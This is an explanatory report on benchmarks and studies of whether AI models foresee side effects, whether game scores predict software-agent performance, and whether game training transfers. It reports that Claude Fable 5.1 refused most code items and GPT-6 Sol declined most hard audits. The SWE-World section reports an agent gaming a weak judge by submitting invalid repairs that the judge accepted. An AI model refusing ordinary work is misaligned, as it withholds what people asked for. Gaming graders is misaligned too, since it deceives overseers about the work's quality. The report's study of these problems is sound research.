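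One audit shows why these items are so hard. A company system decides whether to allow changes to a resource's status. Each resource has a hidden number, called its capability. Under the rules given at the start of the history, a resource's status depends on the remainder when the sum of its capability and version number is divided by four: 0 means provisioned, 1 active, 2 suspended and 3 retired. Over the next 720 turns, the system sets or changes one resource's capability 49 times without ever displaying it. The final action requires decisions on 24 requests.

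GPT-6 Astra correctly calculated this resource's capability as 89. Adding the version number, 60, gives 149, which leaves a remainder of 1. That remainder means the resource is active, so the system allows the request. Grok 4.6 applied the status rule correctly but used the wrong capability, 262. That gives a total of 322 and a remainder of 2, which would mean the resource is suspended, so Grok predicted a refusal.

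This was typical of the 76 audits of this kind. GPT-6 Astra got the capability exactly right for 84% of requests and Grok for 4%, yet 92% of the statuses Grok reported followed correctly from its own numbers. The models had all the rules, so looking them up would not have helped. Most models lacked an accurate record of the state, which is close to what Cui and colleagues call situated awareness. The models also made some errors in applying the rules. In this family of audits and a related one, four of the other leading models made the right decision in 61% to 91% of the cases where they had the state right, compared with over 99% for GPT-6 Astra.

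GPT-6 Sol's failures were also partly due to stopping early. On 357 of the hardest audits, it declined to answer 285, typically after about 1,300 tokens of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra typically wrote about 28,700 tokens per answer on the same audits.

An ordinary program can do this bookkeeping. Saban and colleagues wrote a second version of the quorum rules, replayed all 76 histories through it, and got every answer right. A coding agent that wrote such a program might therefore pass audits that its model fails when answering directly, but GlobeBench doesn't test this. To write the program, the agent would need to know all the rules, as the models did here.

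Recording dependencies explicitly may also help, particularly further along a cascade. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, studied assistants that remember facts about a user. Suppose an assistant knows the user is free on Friday afternoon, concludes that a three o'clock review is possible, and plans to book it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. If the assistant corrects only the user's availability, it may still book the review.

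Wang and colleagues built a memory system that stores which conclusions depend on which facts. It finds these links by prompting a model to judge whether each conclusion would still hold if a given fact were no longer true. On 50 test cases, the system scored 6.9 points higher than an earlier memory system when the effects were one link away, and 26.0 points higher when they were three or more links away. The team wrote both the cases and its own version of the earlier system, so the advantage might be smaller in an independent test.

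### How small errors add up

GlobeBench counts an answer as wrong if any value in it is wrong. In another audit, GPT-5.5 gave one account balance as −95 instead of −94, which also made a total off by one. It got no credit, although the other 88 fields were correct.

Long answers would score poorly under this rule even if the model predicted each change as accurately as it does in short answers. If a model predicts each change correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* changes right with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

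| Accuracy per change | All 5 right | All 20 right | All 88 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 41% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | about 0.01% |

The last column matches the ServiceNow incident update that produced 88 logged changes. A model would need to be about 99.2% accurate on each change to have an even chance of predicting all 88. A model that looked nearly perfect in a game with one change per move could therefore fail this task most of the time, even if it reasoned about each change equally well.

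Real errors are not independent, though. Grok's wrong capability also made its voting weights, status and decision wrong. In the calendar example, a model gets all ten days right if it finds the pattern and probably gets all ten wrong if it doesn't. This clustering makes completely correct answers more common than the table suggests at the same average accuracy.

The scoring method also matters a great deal. If the model with 95% accuracy predicts 88 changes and gets 84 right, its intersection over union (IoU) is 84 ÷ (88 + 88 − 84), or 91%, even though it would get the whole set right only about once in a hundred attempts. The models tested on World of Workflows averaged around 20% by IoU. Small errors adding up cannot explain scores that low, because every correct change raises IoU.

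The more useful score depends on what the prediction is for. Predicting 87 out of 88 changes is an excellent result if the missed change is a routine log entry, but not if it is the failure of the nightly report, the only change that mattered to the developer.

### Games, code and company software compared

GlobeBench also allows a direct comparison between games and software, because the same models answered items from both under the same scoring.

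| Domain | All items | Share of items at L3 | L3 items only | Adjusted for item type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 27.8% | 44% | 6.9% | 23.2% |
| Company software | 25.5% | 40% | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| Code | 16.2% | 66% | 4.3% | 19.4% |
| Mathematics and science | 11.7% | 87% | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Dialogue | 11.8% | 84% | 5.2% | 21.4% |

Saban and colleagues say that the differences in the first column of scores largely follow each domain's share of L3 items. On L3 items alone, games and code differ by less than three points, while the gap between L0 and L3 is 38 points. This suggests that an item's structure matters much more than its setting. But L3 scores are near 5%, which leaves little room for domains to differ, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks.

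The last column estimates how each domain would score if all had the same mix of impact radius, reach-back and error messages. After this adjustment, company software scores lowest, seven points below games. Its unadjusted score is probably higher because it has two-thirds of the items whose correct answer is an error or a refusal, and models get those right more often. The adjusted figures still count Claude's refusals to answer as failures, and the refusal rate varied by domain. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused 374 of the 526 code items but only 11 of the 334 game items. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, had no such refusals. It scored 53% on games, 56% on company software and 46% on code, so it showed no general advantage in games.

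The software in GlobeBench is also less realistic than the names of its domains suggest. Some of the company items run on Odoo, a real business package, but 955 of the 1,632 items run on simulators whose rules the researchers wrote. They also used some templates in more than one domain. For instance, the audits with hidden capabilities have company-software and game versions. Two items that share a template and differ mainly in vocabulary are likely to get similar scores.

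For the skeptics, the more serious limitation is that Saban and colleagues kept an item only if the model could see all the information it needed. That makes the test fair, but it rules out unlisted dependencies like the one in the renamed-column example, where the developer had never seen the query that broke. The results therefore support a narrow version of the claim that foresight is one general skill, namely that models have much the same trouble with games as with software when they can see the rules and the history.

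## Whether game scores and software scores rise together across models

GlobeBench found that models had about as much trouble with games as with software once they could see the rules. Those figures were averages over many models, so they don't show whether the models that do best in games also do best with software. This is the weakest of the three senses of transfer, and testing it requires comparing how the same models rank in games and in software.

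The usual measure is Spearman's *rank correlation*. Suppose five models finish a game in the order A, B, C, D, E and a software test in the order B, A, C, E, D. Four of them move by one place and C stays where it was. The formula squares these differences in rank, adds them up, and adjusts for the number of models, *n*:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

Here that gives 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, opposite orders −1, and unrelated orders about 0. The calculation uses only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter that one score is a percentage and the other is in game points.

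### Six video games and twenty other tests

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tests models on Sokoban, Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game in which the player catches witnesses in contradictions. When models played from screenshots alone, 40% of runs did no better than random play. The researchers therefore added aids, including a written description of the board and a memory of recent moves with notes on what to avoid. With these aids, 87% of runs beat random play.

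They then ranked eight of their 13 models on the games and on 20 outside tests of factual knowledge, physics, mathematics, coding, vision, language and puzzles. They left Super Mario out of the main comparison because its scores varied too much from run to run. Models that did well in Sokoban also tended to do well in mathematics and coding. Performance in Ace Attorney correlated with performance on a language test, Tetris and 2048 with puzzles, and Candy Crush with coding.

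Candy Crush is the most relevant of these games to side effects, since one swap can set off a chain of further matches and a good player tries to foresee it. Sokoban has almost no cascades, yet its scores rose with coding scores too, so the link between these games and coding is probably something broader than foreseeing cascades. The coding tests were also programming exercises, and none measured an agent changing a running system.

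The researchers also tried to predict how the models ranked on each game from their rankings in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.93 for Sokoban, 0.86 for Candy Crush, 0.85 for *Ace Attorney* and 0.83 for Tetris, but only 0.25 for 2048.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers fitted six numbers (five weights and an offset) to eight models and measured each correlation on those same eight. An ordinary regression of that size would typically reach a correlation of about 0.85 on random numbers. The researchers ruled out negative weights, which makes a high correlation less likely to arise by chance, but the results still depend heavily on the choice of tests. Replacing the language and physics tests with tests of factual knowledge and puzzles raised the correlation for 2048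 from 0.25 to 0.73.

### How little eight models can show

Three of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, scored zero in Sokoban even with the aids. They were also the only three that didn't reason at length before answering. Such reasoning also helps with mathematics and coding, so this difference alone could explain much of the agreement between the rankings.

A sample this small also leaves a lot to chance. The standard way to estimate how much is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its error is roughly the same size everywhere:

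*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

If game and software scores have a correlation of 0.8 across eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.96 (Fisher's *z* = 1.10, standard error = 0.45). A game ranking would be nearly useless for choosing a model if the true correlation were 0.2, and almost as good as the software test itself if it were 0.96.

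| Models tested | Range compatible with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Even these ranges are optimistic, because the method assumes that the eight models are independent of one another, and OpenAI made four of them. Comparing five games with 20 tests also produces 100 correlations. Even if no game were related to any test, about five of these would be above 0.74 or below -0.74 by chance, and a reader looking for patterns would notice those first. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes a similar case in agent safety research, where a trade-off between two safety tests appeared in a small panel of models and then disappeared.

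### The general factor

Studies with far more models leave little doubt that scores on different tests tend to rise together. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability contributed to performance on all the tests.

*Factor analysis* is the statistical method that grew out of this idea. It treats each score as a sum of three parts:

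score = (loading × general factor) + what is specific to the test + chance

A test's *loading* measures how strongly it depends on the general factor. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests, adding more factors if one isn't enough. Many studies use a similar method called *principal component analysis*. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and its second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

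Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both methods to public leaderboard data covering 12 tests and 96 configurations, each of which is a model at a particular reasoning setting. One of the tests is Terminal-Bench, in which agents work at a computer's command line. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. The second figure mostly restates the first, because if 12 tests all correlate at 0.79 with one another, the first component has to capture (1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12, or 81%, of the variation. It doesn't explain why the correlations are high.

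Other collections of tests give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five tests. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the idea of general ability furthest. Working largely at Epoch AI, they gave each of 179 models one number for capability and then used it to predict the model's scores on 38 tests:

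score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. On tests with scores for more than 40 models, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average.

The same capability score also predicted how well agents do on long tasks. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the longest tasks a model can complete reliably, where length is the time a person would need. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length. To be a useful predictor of software work, a game score would have to improve on predictions made from capability alone.

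### Newer models, bigger models

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time, but much of it remains after accounting for release date. Krakauer estimated how much each test score rose with release date and subtracted that trend. The first component captured 90% of the variation before this adjustment and 77% of the remaining variation after it. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

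Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 19 reasoning tasks on a leaderboard of open models. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from model size. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and Kearns argues that this factor largely reflects size.

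Kearns found that the general factor split into several smaller ones in an analysis that included model size and converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The conversion alone had much the same effect. With the conversion but without model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. How dominant the general factor looks therefore depends partly on the scale used for the scores.

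People choosing between models usually compare ones that are similar in date and size, since the candidates are all recent and fairly large. Correlations are weaker among models that differ less. For example, if game and software scores correlate at 0.8 across a wide collection of models, the correlation would be about 0.55 within a group whose game scores are half as spread out.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor has been weakening as models specialize. On four tests, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the following months, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that the drop is only suggestive, because the last group contains only four models.

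Krakauer also removed the general factor from the five-test data and found that seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative. Most of this is a result of arithmetic rather than evidence of specialization. Removing a model's general level leaves only how far it scored above or below that level on each test, and these differences must roughly cancel out. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. A coding test still correlated with school arithmetic, and competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science questions.

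### Where one number is not enough

Software is one of the areas where predicting scores from a single capability number produces noticeable errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs for agents to fix, the formula from Ho and colleagues predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also describe Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was general capability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

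This second component matters for the comparison with games. Heavy training on code can make a model better at software than its general level suggests. That training might also make the model better at foreseeing what a change to a program will break, without necessarily raising its text-adventure score.

Coding doesn't behave like a single skill either. In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. They used records of how developers use completion tools to define six kinds of task, including calling a specialized library, extending a pattern in existing code, and working out what surrounding code is for. They then calculated rank correlations between scores on the different kinds of task, treating each model in each language as a separate case.

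The average correlation was 0.44, well below Zhu's 0.79. Scores for understanding the code's purpose correlated at 0.74 with scores for extending a pattern, but at only 0.16 with scores for using a library correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat GPT-5.5 at extending patterns (60.4% to 48.8%) but lost at completing complicated syntax (32.4% to 51.4%). Since model rankings can differ this much between two kinds of coding, it would be surprising if a text adventure could be used to rank models correctly for all software work.

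DevBench's 54 cases come from only nine models, and its tasks are short, averaging about 58 lines of code. They test what a model writes at one point in a file, which a model can do well without knowing what the change will affect elsewhere. Some of the correlations may also be too high. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 0% overall in C#, so it failed at all six kinds of task there, which makes scores on the different kinds look more closely related.

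Progress has also differed between kinds of agent work. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines results from 30 tests, mostly of agents, in five groups, including programming, office work and using websites. The best agents had largely mastered the tests of choosing and calling software tools, were improving fastest in programming, and had the most trouble with office work. The comparison is rough because ten of the tests have results for only five agents. The same model could also lead in every group despite the uneven progress. The paper's overall capability scores rank models similarly to an Epoch AI index based on Ho and colleagues' formula (rank correlation 0.84).

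### A high correlation with nothing specific behind it

If text-adventure scores and software scores were found to correlate at about 0.8, the reason could be that both tests measure foresight about side effects. The correlation could equally come from general ability alone.

If scores on a game and a software test each correlate at 0.9 with general ability, and the two have nothing else in common, their scores will still correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A model that is good at one will usually be good at the other because general ability helps with both.

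A *partial correlation* removes this effect. Write *r*<sub>GS</sub> for the correlation between game and software, and *r*<sub>GA</sub> and *r*<sub>SA</sub> for the correlation of each with general ability. The part that general ability doesn't explain is:

(*r*<sub>GS</sub> − *r*<sub>GA</sub> × *r*<sub>SA</sub>) ÷ √((1 − *r*<sub>GA</sub>²) × (1 − *r*<sub>SA</sub>²))

In this example, an observed correlation of 0.81 leaves a partial correlation of 0. An observed correlation of 0.85 would leave 0.21, and one of 0.90 would leave 0.47. Correlations of 0.81 and 0.90 would look much alike on a chart, but only 0.90 would be good evidence of a further link between game scores and software scores.

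Researchers can't measure general ability directly, so they have to correct for it using an imperfect index built from other tests. Suppose the index correlates at 0.9 with true general ability. The game and the software test then each correlate at 0.81 with the index, and the formula leaves a correlation of 0.45 between them, even though they still share nothing but general ability. A researcher could easily mistake that remaining correlation for evidence of a shared skill.

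Comparing the game with one that doesn't require foresight would help test whether foresight explains a correlation with software scores. TALES includes such a game, Simon Says, in which the player only repeats commands. If Simon Says predicted software scores as well as the Jericho games did, foresight could hardly explain the correlation.

### A real link that noise conceals

Chance can also make a correlation look too low. A test's *reliability* is roughly the correlation researchers would get if they gave it twice to the same models. Random variation in either test weakens its correlation with anything else:

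observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between game and software scores is 0.8 and the tests' reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.52. Noise in the tests could therefore make two closely related skills look only loosely related.

Noise on this scale is realistic. In lmgame-Bench's Super Mario test, GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1,778. On the software side, the October results for World of Workflows came from a single attempt at 20 jobs.

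Noise lowers the correlation between game and software scores, while general ability raises it. With the same reliabilities, the 0.81 that comes from general ability alone would also appear as 0.52. An observed correlation of 0.52 could therefore reflect a strong link specific to side effects or no such link at all. Repeating each test several times would reduce the noise, but only correcting for general ability could show which explanation is right.

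### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have correlated text-adventure scores directly with the scores of software agents. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested language models on *Zork* by itself. The 30 tests that Krsteski and colleagues collected include plenty of software work but no text adventures. GlobeBench has 20 models with scores for both games and company software, which makes it a promising source, but its models predict the result of one action and don't play a game or finish a job. (lmgame-Bench also trained a model on Sokoban, but that experiment concerns the effect of training.)

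Two studies use methods close to what such a comparison would need. One of them, *AGC-Bench* (2026), found that scores on different kinds of creative work rose together across 83 models, and then tested whether reasoning ability explained this. The shared creativity factor remained after controlling for a measure of reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but nobody has run the same test on game scores.

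Zhu's method is stricter because it tests predictions. Zhu left out one test at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. For the four tests closest to paid work, the squared error was 0.037 lower with three factors than with one, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. This improvement was small and reversed with another family of prediction methods, but it suggests that the scores contain a little useful information beyond general ability. A study of games could similarly predict software scores from a general index, then add the game score and check whether predictions improve for models left out of the fitting.

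The software score would have to reflect side effects, for example by counting only jobs that an agent finishes without breaking a hidden rule. Ordinary coding scores may not match what users value. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared differences between models on seven software tests with differences in users' ratings, and found a correlation of 0.66 for one pair of models and −0.11 for another.

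The study would also need many more models than the eight with task-completion results in World of Workflows, the closest match on the software side. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 would require about 30 independent models, and detecting one of 0.3 would require about 85. TALES already has game scores for 76 configurations, although many of those are versions of the same models.

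## Whether training in simple worlds improves performance elsewhere

Practice at games might make an agent better at software even if game scores can't identify the best software agent. So far, training on games has helped models with some other puzzles but has often made them worse in other simulated worlds. Models trained on records of real software have shown the clearest gains on real software.

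### How a model learns from a game

In *reinforcement learning*, a model plays a game many times and a program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the model so that the choices it made in better attempts become more likely. Nobody has to show it a good solution. One common method compares each attempt with others at the same puzzle:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

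Suppose a model tries a Sokoban puzzle eight times and earns 10 points for each of two solutions and nothing for the six failures. The average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 4.3. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes every choice in the successful attempts more likely, including any that didn't help. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle.

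Training rewards only what the game scores, so a model rewarded for getting through the pumping station's north door would learn to pull the lever even if that flooded the cellar.

### Sokoban practice on a small model

*lmgame-Bench* trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One copy practised Sokoban with a single box on a six-by-six board. Another practised a small version of Tetris with two kinds of block and no rotation. The table gives success rates in percent.

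| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, in sentences | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, as a two-dimensional table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
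| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Blocksworld is a puzzle about stacking blocks, in this case three. The three Blocksworld rows show scores on the same puzzles written in different notations. Training on Sokoban more than tripled the score on the two-dimensional version but did not change the score on the version written in sentences, even though the model still failed about a third of those puzzles. If the training had improved planning in general, all three scores should have risen. The model may instead have become better at reading positions from a compact layout, which Sokoban also requires.

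The gain on Blocksworld seems to come from training on the game, because another copy of the model, trained on school mathematics instead, improved little or not at all on Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld. This comparison did not include WebShop, though.

The WebShop result needs such a control more, because it depends heavily on the prompt. The score in the table rose from 7.0 to 19.1 with training, using a prompt that required the model to write out its thoughts before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model scored 37.9, and two Sokoban-trained versions scored 41.8 and 43.8. The untrained model could therefore already shop much better than its score of 7.0 suggested, and most of the rise to 19.1 may reflect better use of the required format.

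BIRD, in which the model turns a question into a database query, is the closest of these tests to software work. After Sokoban practice, the model answered about 45 of 256 questions correctly, down from 64. It is just possible that this drop was due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. BIRD also allows only one reply per question, so it is a weak test of whether the model can foresee what a change will break.

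### What a model loses when it specializes

A larger experiment found that training in one environment usually reduces success in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four environments and tested it on the other three. They repeated each run three times and averaged the last four saved versions of the model.

The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its success rates there could hardly fall. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained Model A briefly on WebShop with reinforcement learning, and Model B on example runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table shows each model's success rates in the worlds it was not trained on afterwards.

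| Start | Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | none | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | near zero |
| Model A | ALFWorld | practised | 15.2 | 14.0 | not tested |
| Model A | WebShop | 10.8 | practised | 12.8 | not tested |
| Model A | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | practised | not tested |
| Model B | none | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Model B | ALFWorld | practised | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
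| Model B | WebShop | 17.0 | practised | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Model B | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | practised | 13.0 |
| Model B | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | practised |

After further training, 16 of the 18 scores were lower. The models did improve in the worlds they practised in. For example, Model A's success in ALFWorld rose by 47 points, while its success in WebShop fell by 19.

Sokoban practice cut Model A's WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, whereas in lmgame-Bench it raised a different model's score from 7.0 to 19.1. The models and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the two models' scores ended fairly close together after starting far apart. Whether game practice appears to help may depend largely on how skilled the model already was at the other task. Model A had also learned to shop only shortly before the Sokoban practice, and such a new skill may be easy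 to lose.

Model B kept more of its WebShop skill than Model A, with its score falling only from 38.3 to 34.0 after the same Sokoban training. Its earlier examples had included WebShop but not Sokoban. After WebShop training, its Sokoban score dropped from 14.1 to 9.0, while Model A's barely changed. Examples from a world seem to help a model keep its skill there during later training, but also to make skills outside the examples somewhat easier to lose.

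### Why Sokoban did less damage than a simulated household

Liu and colleagues ranked the training worlds by how well models trained in them performed elsewhere. When training started from Model B, ScienceWorld ranked first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism doesn't explain this order, because Sokoban, an abstract grid, ranked above ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. Sokoban's advantage was inconsistent, though. When training started from Model A, Sokoban reduced the WebShop score as much as ALFWorld did.

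Two other properties fit the order better. *State information richness* is how much the model has to read at each step, which Liu and colleagues measured in characters. *Planning complexity* is how hard it is to make a long plan. They estimated it from the average number of steps Model B took, counting every failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Training world | Characters per state | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
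| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two worlds that preserved the most are high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but needs shorter plans, and ALFWorld has short descriptions. But ALFWorld's average is only 1.5 steps below ScienceWorld's, and the second measure depends on both task length and how often this particular model fails. With only four worlds, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well. Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

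They also checked whether Sokoban training had reduced performance elsewhere less because the model had learned less from it. Doubling the Sokoban training roughly doubled the model's improvement at the game, and Sokoban kept its place in the overall ranking. But Model B's ScienceWorld score fell further, from 13.0 to 9.7, about the same as after ALFWorld training.

In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues kept the tasks the same but added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions in half of the training attempts. Compared with ordinary training, this raised 11 of 15 scores in other worlds, lowered three and left one unchanged. Model A's WebShop score after Sokoban training, for instance, was 24.8 with the added details and 15.0 without them. This is good evidence that richer descriptions reduce the damage to performance in other worlds, but 14 of the 15 scores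 were still lower than before training.

Requiring the model to write out its reasoning also affected how well training carried over. Model B scored 1.0 on WebShop after practising ALFWorld without written reasoning, and 30.5 after practising with it. Yet Model A learned ALFWorld itself slightly better without written reasoning, reaching 77% instead of 73%. This suggests that a model can learn to do well in one game in ways that don't help it in other tasks.

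Training with irrelevant details may also teach the model to ignore side effects, because it can safely ignore everything unrelated to its goal during training, and side effects are unrelated to the goal too. The developer who renamed the `region` column, for example, needed to notice a nightly report that seemed unrelated to the new web form. Liu and colleagues measured only whether models completed their tasks, so their results don't show whether the added details made models better or worse at noticing side effects.

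### Training a model to predict the world

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues trained models to predict what would happen next in an environment. Predicting this is closer to foreseeing side effects than learning to win. They trained on records of GPT-4o playing text environments, including its failures. They also used StableToolBench, a collection of calls to online tools. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, including a replay test explained below.

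| Environment | Training examples | Next state exactly right | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40,000 games | 99.9% | 96% |
| ScienceWorld | 40,000 games | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 40,000 games | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 70,000 sessions | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench | 160,000 single calls | 48.9% | not tested |

Exact matching is a harsh standard when the same result can be worded in several ways, as in TextWorld and tool calls. A looser score for tool calls, based on shared words, was 79%. Even so, tool calls were much harder to learn. Accuracy in the three game-like worlds levelled off after about 20,000 examples, but accuracy on tool calls was still rising at 160,000.

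When it earned the near-perfect scores, the predicting model also had information that software engineers rarely have. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, it received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the player can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. For the renamed column, the equivalent would be a list of every program that used it.

The replay test checks whether small errors add up over a whole task. An agent plays inside the trained model, which predicts the environment's response to each command. The experimenters then enter the same commands in the real environment and compare their success rate with the agent's rate when it plays there directly. In WebShop, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of tasks when it played directly. The commands it had chosen inside the model completed 16.5%, a ratio of 56%.

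A plan that works in the model can also fail in the real game. GPT-4o-mini won every TextWorld game it played inside the model, but the same commands won only 69% of the real games. The test measures only whether the goal was reached, so a game in which a command also broke something unrelated would still count as a success.

GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100% when each WebShop session began with actual search results. The model could simulate the rest of a shopping trip well enough, but it couldn't guess what the shop sold. This fits the view that reasoning carries over, while the facts of a particular system have to be looked up.

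Li and colleagues also compared joint training on several environments with separate training on each, using 1,000 examples per environment. Joint training improved accuracy overall, especially in TextWorld and WebShop. But on StableToolBench, the environment most like software, a model trained on it alone did better. Nair and colleagues' fine-tuned models were similarly limited on company systems unlike those in their training.

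### Simulators that learn from real software

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a simple game and then tested it on repairing or operating real software. BIRD is the closest test, and scores on it fell. The experiments that show gains on real software use simulators that were themselves trained on software.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict the next state as text. It separates physical worlds, such as households, from digital ones, such as websites, terminals and code repositories. Training data for both often come from recordings of agents in the environment the model is meant to imitate. A simulator trained on recordings from real software can replace that software during practice, but its success doesn't show that a simulated household or box puzzle could do the same.

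One such simulator, described in *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to predict the output of programs and tests. This avoids the expense of a separate, fully equipped environment for each project. The project's files are real, so reading and editing work normally. Sun, Song and colleagues collected two sets of 5,700 example repairs from the same expert agents, one with simulated runs and one with real runs, and trained a coding model on each.

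The two versions did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real bugs. The one trained on simulated runs fixed 52.2% and the other 51.4%, a difference of four bugs. So practice on simulated runs can be as useful as practice on real ones. However, the simulator was itself trained on real runs. During practice it also had access to a correct fix for each bug, which the agent did not have and which would not be available for a new bug.

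The simulator was less reliable at predicting what a particular change would do. Sun and colleagues tested an agent that fixed 68.4% of the bugs with real feedback but 60.2% with simulated feedback. The best model for predicting whether a finished repair would pass its tests was right 77% of the time. When reinforcement learning used a weaker version of that model to judge repairs, the agent learned to submit short, invalid repairs that the model wrongly accepted.

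*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes closest to showing that training in prediction improves software work. The team used records of real sessions to train a model to predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including terminals, code repositories, websites and phones. During this training, the model made one prediction at a time and never acted. The team then tested it as an agent without further training.

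| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug repair | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, bug repair | 42.2% | 47.4% |
| BFCL v4, choosing and calling tools | 62.3% | 71.3% |

One task suggests how the training might help. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the list's address as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would apply its routing rules first, so it kept changing those rules until time ran out. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would check its list of valid recipients first, so it added the address there, and the task's tests passed. Across Terminal-Bench, 78.3% of the model's explicit predictions were correct after the training, up from 69.9% before.

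Knowing which rule a system applies first is part of following a cascade, so this is relevant evidence. But the comparison has no control model trained for as long on something else, so some of the gain could come from better general habits. One reason to suspect this is that, in another result from the same team, training only on terminal sessions also improved predictions about code repositories, web searches and other tools. Those gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very fast for learning how unfamiliar systems behave. Another language model assigned the scores, grading format and style as well as facts.

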